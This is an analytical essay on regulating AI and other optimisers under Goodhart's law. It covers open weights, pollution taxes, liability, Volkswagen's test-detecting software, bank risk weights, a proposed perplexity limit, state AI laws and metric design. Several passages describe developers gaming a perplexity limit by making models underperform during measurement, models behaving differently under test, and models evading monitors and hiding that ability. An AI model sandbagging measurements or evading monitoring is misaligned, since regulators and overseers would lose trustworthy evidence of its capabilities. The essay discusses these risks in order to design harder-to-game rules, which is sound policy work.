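Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued for openness in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to proposals that governments license the development of powerful models. He compared such models to general-purpose computers, whose makers can't guarantee that nobody will misuse them, and said laws should cover harmful uses instead. He warned that restricting access would leave a few companies and officials with the full models and a great deal of power over everyone else, and that the models might leak or be stolen anyway. He thought wide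 access would let more people study the risks and build defences.

The case against open weights is that a release can't be undone. If a company finds that a model on its own servers is helping criminals, it can correct it for every user at once or cut the criminals off. Once people have downloaded the model, a correction reaches only those who choose to install it. Users can also train away the model's refusals, and the developer can't see what they do with it. As with the ten laboratories, it takes only one developer to release a model, so the most optimistic one decides for everyone.

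If open-weight models lag only slightly behind the leading closed ones, openness can stop a few companies from getting far ahead, as Howard wanted. But a short lag also means that when a closed model has a dangerous ability, people may soon be able to download a similar model without its safeguards.

Wide access should help most with threats that defenders can prepare for, such as attacks on software flaws that they can find and fix first. The balance of benefit and risk would change if a model could help someone do damage that nobody can defend against in time, such as releasing a new disease. Howard's argument is weakest for such threats, because a law against the harmful use could be enforced only after the harm was done.

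### Repairing a cost function from outside

Openness is most useful for finding flaws that people will recognise when they see them. If each of 100 readers has an independent 5% chance of spotting a flaw, the chance that at least one spots it is over 99%. More readers won't help if the flaw is an omitted feature that none of them has thought about.

Publishing a rule doesn't settle disagreements about values. Once people know that X's code counts a reply as 27 likes, they can argue that it should count as five, but they can't use the code to determine who is right. The competition for attention between X and other platforms also isn't governed by a rule that X could publish. If X stopped rewarding posts that provoke replies, it might lose users to a platform that still rewarded them.

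Finding a flaw also doesn't give outsiders the power to fix it. X repaired the weakness in Community Notes after its own staff had helped to find it, and the company gave up little by doing so. A change that reduced the time people spend on X would be a harder test of its willingness to fix flaws. Bekavac and Mayer present their list of 13 missing parts as things for researchers to request under European law, and without such a law X could refuse.

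## Regulation

Outsiders who find a flaw in X's ranking code can only ask the company to fix it, whereas a regulator can order the company to do so. A regulator can also act on a whole market, which has no owner whom outsiders could ask for a change. Korinek and Balwit argue that outside pressure of this kind will generally be needed to make AI systems serve both society and their operators.

A regulator can act without a complete cost function. It can tax or ban a harm that it knows the objective omits, or make companies pay for damage afterwards. It can also require audits and disclosure, or limit how strongly a company optimises.

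### Taxing an omitted harm

Suppose a factory that makes *q* tonnes of paint a month earns a profit of 12*q* − *q*², in thousands of pounds. Making each tonne also puts waste into a river, which costs the fisheries downstream £4,000, but the factory's cost function doesn't include this loss.

| Paint (tonnes) | Profit before tax (£000) | Damage to fisheries (£000) | Profit minus damage (£000) |
|---|---|---|---|
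| 2 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| 8 | 32 | 32 | 0 |

Without a tax, the factory makes 6 tonnes, because that brings the highest profit. If the government taxes the waste at £4,000 for each tonne of paint, the last column becomes the factory's own profit, and it cuts production to 4 tonnes. The £16,000 of tax isn't lost, because the government can spend it.

The regulator has to measure the waste and estimate the damage, but it doesn't have to know the factory's costs or tell it how much to make. A tax based on a somewhat wrong estimate can still help. If the tax is half the right size, the factory makes 5 tonnes and profit minus damage is 15, so the tax delivers three quarters of the possible improvement. If the tax is twice the right size, the factory makes only 2 tonnes, and the result is no better than with no tax.

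Taxing the wrong quantity can be a bigger mistake. Suppose the factory could rent a filter for £6,000 a month that cuts the damage to £1,000 a tonne. If the waste is taxed, the factory will rent the filter and make 5.5 tonnes of paint, and its profit, minus the damage and the filter's rent, will rise to about £24,000. If the tax is on paint, which is much easier to count, the factory won't rent the filter because doing so wouldn't reduce its tax.

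A ban requires less information because the regulator only has to detect the waste. But if no filter removes all of it, a ban closes the factory, and in this example that is worse than leaving the river unprotected. Bans make more sense when the harm is so severe that no amount of paint could justify it.

### Liability after the event

Taxes and bans cover only harms that somebody has already identified. Liability can cover harms that nobody foresaw, because a court can award damages for them, much as a judge fills a gap in an incomplete contract. It also gives companies, which usually know their products best, a reason to look for such harms themselves.

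Liability works only if the victims can prove what caused the damage and the company can pay for it. Suppose an AI company worth $1 billion has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected payment is only $1 million a year. It would therefore turn down a safety measure that cost $10 million a year, even if the measure removed the risk entirely. A law could make the company insure itself for the full amount, if any insurer were willing to estimate such a risk and able to cover it, but no payment would undo a permanent catastrophe.

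### Cars that recognised the test

Regulators usually have to judge compliance by a test, which is also a proxy. American rules limited how much nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that damages the lungs, a diesel car could emit. Officials measured it in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that used signals such as the steering wheel's position to detect when a car was on the rollers, and turned the emission controls fully on only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen admitted this in September 2015, by which time it had put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

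Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that had expected American diesels to be clean.

Carmakers can also legally improve their laboratory test results, for example by choosing special tyres. The same council estimated that the gap between European cars' official and everyday carbon dioxide emissions grew from about 9% in 2001 to about 42% in 2015. The European Union has since added road tests for nitrogen oxides. Traffic and weather make these tests harder to prepare for, although the rules still define which journeys count.

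Volkswagen's engineers had to write their software deliberately, whereas a reward-seeking language model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it.

### Bank risk weights

Banks have to fund part of their lending with their own capital, so that shareholders absorb the first losses. International rules first agreed in Basel in 1988 set the minimum at 8% of a bank's assets, after multiplying each asset by a weight meant to reflect its risk. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks faced weights like these:

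| Asset worth $100 | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Loan to a company | 100% | $8.00 |
| Home mortgages | 50% | $4.00 |
| Top-rated security backed by mortgages | 20% | $1.60 |
| US government bonds | 0% | $0 |

Under the capital rules, a bank could sell its mortgages, buy top-rated securities made out of other people's mortgages, and cut its required capital by 60%. That was reasonable if the securities were that much safer. But their low risk weight increased demand for them, and the firms that issued them paid the agencies that rated them. When American house prices fell, many of the ratings turned out to be far too high. A bank with only $1.60 of capital behind each $100 of securities becomes insolvent if their value drops by 2%. The risk weights were only one cause of the crisis, but they encouraged banks to hold assets whose risk the rules understated.

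Regulators have since added a second rule, the leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total assets, whatever their risk weights. This rule would be a worse proxy on its own, because a bank would need the same $3 per $100 for the safest bond and the riskiest loan. The two rules work better together than either does alone, because the bank with top-rated securities now needs $3 instead of $1.60, while a bank that lends to companies still needs $8 (ignoring differences in what each rule counts as capital).

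### Limiting AI by perplexity

*Take Goodhart Seriously* called for a limit on optimisation itself, and regulators would need a way to measure optimisation to set one. AI laws have mostly used the amount of computation it takes to train a model. California's law, for example, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. But Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He said better algorithms had produced much of the recent progress, and that an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face had escaped regulation because of the threshold.

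In November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for comparing models by perplexity instead. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, and its log-perplexity (or loss) is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Developers measure this after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code or solve problems.

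Pachocki expected major new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached some milestone in monitoring their models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea on 30 November. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

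The proposal came as progress on the measure was speeding up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted OpenAI's figures for its models since GPT-3.5 and found that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken a developer eleven months at the old rate, but would take about seven weeks at the new one.

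OpenAI calculated these figures on its own private code, so other companies would need a shared set of texts and an agreed unit. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one model divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.69 and 0.50. David Manheim (Davidmanheim, 2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, and OpenAI staff quickly replied that this adjustment would not be hard.

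Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but said it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. The table combines the comparisons in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), and uses Anthropic's overall score for capability.

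| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make the loss look worse while barely reducing the model's abilities. Suppose the limit is a loss of 0.70 and a model would score 0.65. The developer could raise the score to 0.70 by training the model to underrate the correct token by a factor of about 150 on one token in a hundred. Like Volkswagen's cars, the model would pass by performing differently during the test. The third objection is that companies limited in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks that could make models more likely to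 depart from what people intend, and Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to recent incidents.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that developers could game a limit on perplexity. Their extreme example is a model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch this, but to catch subtler tricks they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Some cases would have no clear answer, because a company might have good reasons to adopt a training method that happened to worsen perplexity.

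Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held. A rival could steal these, or a company could use them all at once when the limit was lifted. They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because a common standard could be amended as people found its faults. Manheim thinks that perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough. A researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers perplexity much better than computation alone, because so much recent progress has come from using computers more efficiently.

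Kaplan's first objection is more serious than the risk of gaming. Auditors may catch a company that sabotages its own measurements, but a company could honestly comply with the limit and still go from a score of 127 to 149. Kaplan wants developers to track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research as well. This would fill the gap, though a model good at evading monitors might also be able to hide that ability in a test.

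### Duties of process

A limit on perplexity or emissions requires companies to achieve a result. A regulator can instead require them to take certain steps, such as assessing a product's risks and publishing the findings. The new American state laws on advanced AI mostly do this. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union's Digital Services Act takes a similar approach to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

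| Law | Applies from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
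| EU, Digital Services Act | August 2023 for the first large platforms | Assess and reduce risks to society, pay for annual independent audits, give researchers data |

These duties apply even if the regulator can't list everything that can go wrong. A company has to look for the risks itself, and outsiders can point out any it has missed. But the company has a lot of influence over the standard it will be judged by. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so the developer's lawyers have a reason to keep the framework's promises vague. Publishing the frameworks partly counteracts this, since critics can compare different companies' promises.

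The American penalties are small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so that fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, which would be $30 million for a company with $500 million in revenue.

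Europe has more experience of enforcement, since two of the three state laws are not yet in force. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain, TikTok Lite, that rewarded users with points for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings, alleging that TikTok had not first assessed the risks, including the risk of addiction. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and in August made a binding promise not to bring them back to the EU. The Commission did not have to prove that the app had made anyone addicted, which could have taken years.

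In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. It found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts X had verified, that X's record of advertisements was inadequate, and that X obstructed researchers who wanted public data. Because these are failures of design and disclosure, the Commission didn't have to show that X's ranking made people angrier, which would have been much harder. The fine also did nothing directly to change that ranking.

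### Box-ticking, capture and delay

A company can write a careful risk assessment and then carry on as before. The document is a proxy for taking care, so a firm under pressure may produce more documents without becoming safer. Audits can have the same weakness, especially when companies choose and pay their own auditors, as the issuers of mortgage securities chose and paid the rating agencies.

Better rules for auditors can reduce this problem. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested such rules in an experiment on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution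 limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The same arrangement might work for AI, although far fewer people can evaluate an advanced model than can measure pollution.

Companies may also shape the rules in their own favour, which economists call regulatory capture. In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential bill drafted by Anthropic. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Without the leak, critics could easily have seen the draft much later.

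The large AI companies don't always want the same rules, which makes regulatory capture harder. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that a Massachusetts proposal has divided them. The proposal would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Companies also sometimes support rules that burden themselves. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

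Slow revision may be the hardest of these problems to solve. Anthropic had backed California's threshold as a starting point, and within about a year of the law's passage some of its own leading models fell below it. If log-perplexity keeps falling at its recent rate, it will drop as far between two annual audits as it would have in seven years at the earlier rate. A legislature can let an agency update the numbers and require it to review them by a set date. Procedural duties also need less updating, because a duty to look for risks covers new ones. Much still depends on how officials apply these duties. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

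### Making a measure harder to game

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), written before the perplexity proposal, recommends that designers first agree on coherent goals and work out what brings them about. It also recommends that they imagine how people will exploit a measure before adopting it. Someone who had done this for the Volkswagen test would probably have asked what a car could do if it recognised the rollers.

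Using several measures helps because anything left unmeasured has a weight of zero, and even a crude measure can improve on that. In the example of the school with 25 teaching hours, an authority that rewards only test scores achieves a value of 5.0, measured by the goal. If it also measures untested subjects and gives them a tenth of the weight, the school spends only a quarter of an hour a week on them, but the value rises to 5.5 because the first hours spent on a neglected subject do the most good. With three tenths of the weight, the untested subjects get about two hours and the value rises to 6.2, against a best possible 7.1. But extra measures are of little use if people can game them all in the same way. Adding a science exam to a mathematics exam, for example, won't help if pupils can copy answers in both.

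Randomisation makes gaming less rewarding. A regulator can draw the weights of its measures by lot at the end of the year, much as the school authority tossed a coin to choose which subjects to examine. If it announces the method of drawing beforehand, officials can't choose weights to favour a friend. A regulator could also apply different measures to different groups at random, then compare the results to see which measures work. However, people may think it unfair to lose money through a draw, and they may put in less effort if they can't tell what will count.

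Choosing the measure afterwards prevents people from preparing for it, but gives whoever chooses it a lot of discretion. Manheim therefore suggests leaving only part of the decision until the end. For example, an independent panel might announce in advance that it will discard any measure that shows signs of gaming. Deciding late delays feedback, so it works poorly where people need to correct their mistakes quickly.

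A regulator can also set a minimum standard instead of rewarding every improvement, which reduces optimisation pressure. Manheim warns that limits can become targets too. When regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, airlines began scheduling crews as close to the cap as they could, so some crews may have worked more than before. He also suggests using a measure only to find problems, without attaching a reward, but this can be hard to maintain. British schools introduced a phonics check to find children who needed help with reading, and it soon became a way to judge teachers.

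Some of these methods would strengthen a perplexity limit. Auditors could choose the test texts at random after a company had finished training, so that the company couldn't sabotage its model's predictions on those texts alone. The company could still make the model worse at predicting text in general, but that might make it less useful to customers. Auditors would also need measures like the ones Kaplan proposed to cover what models learn after pretraining.
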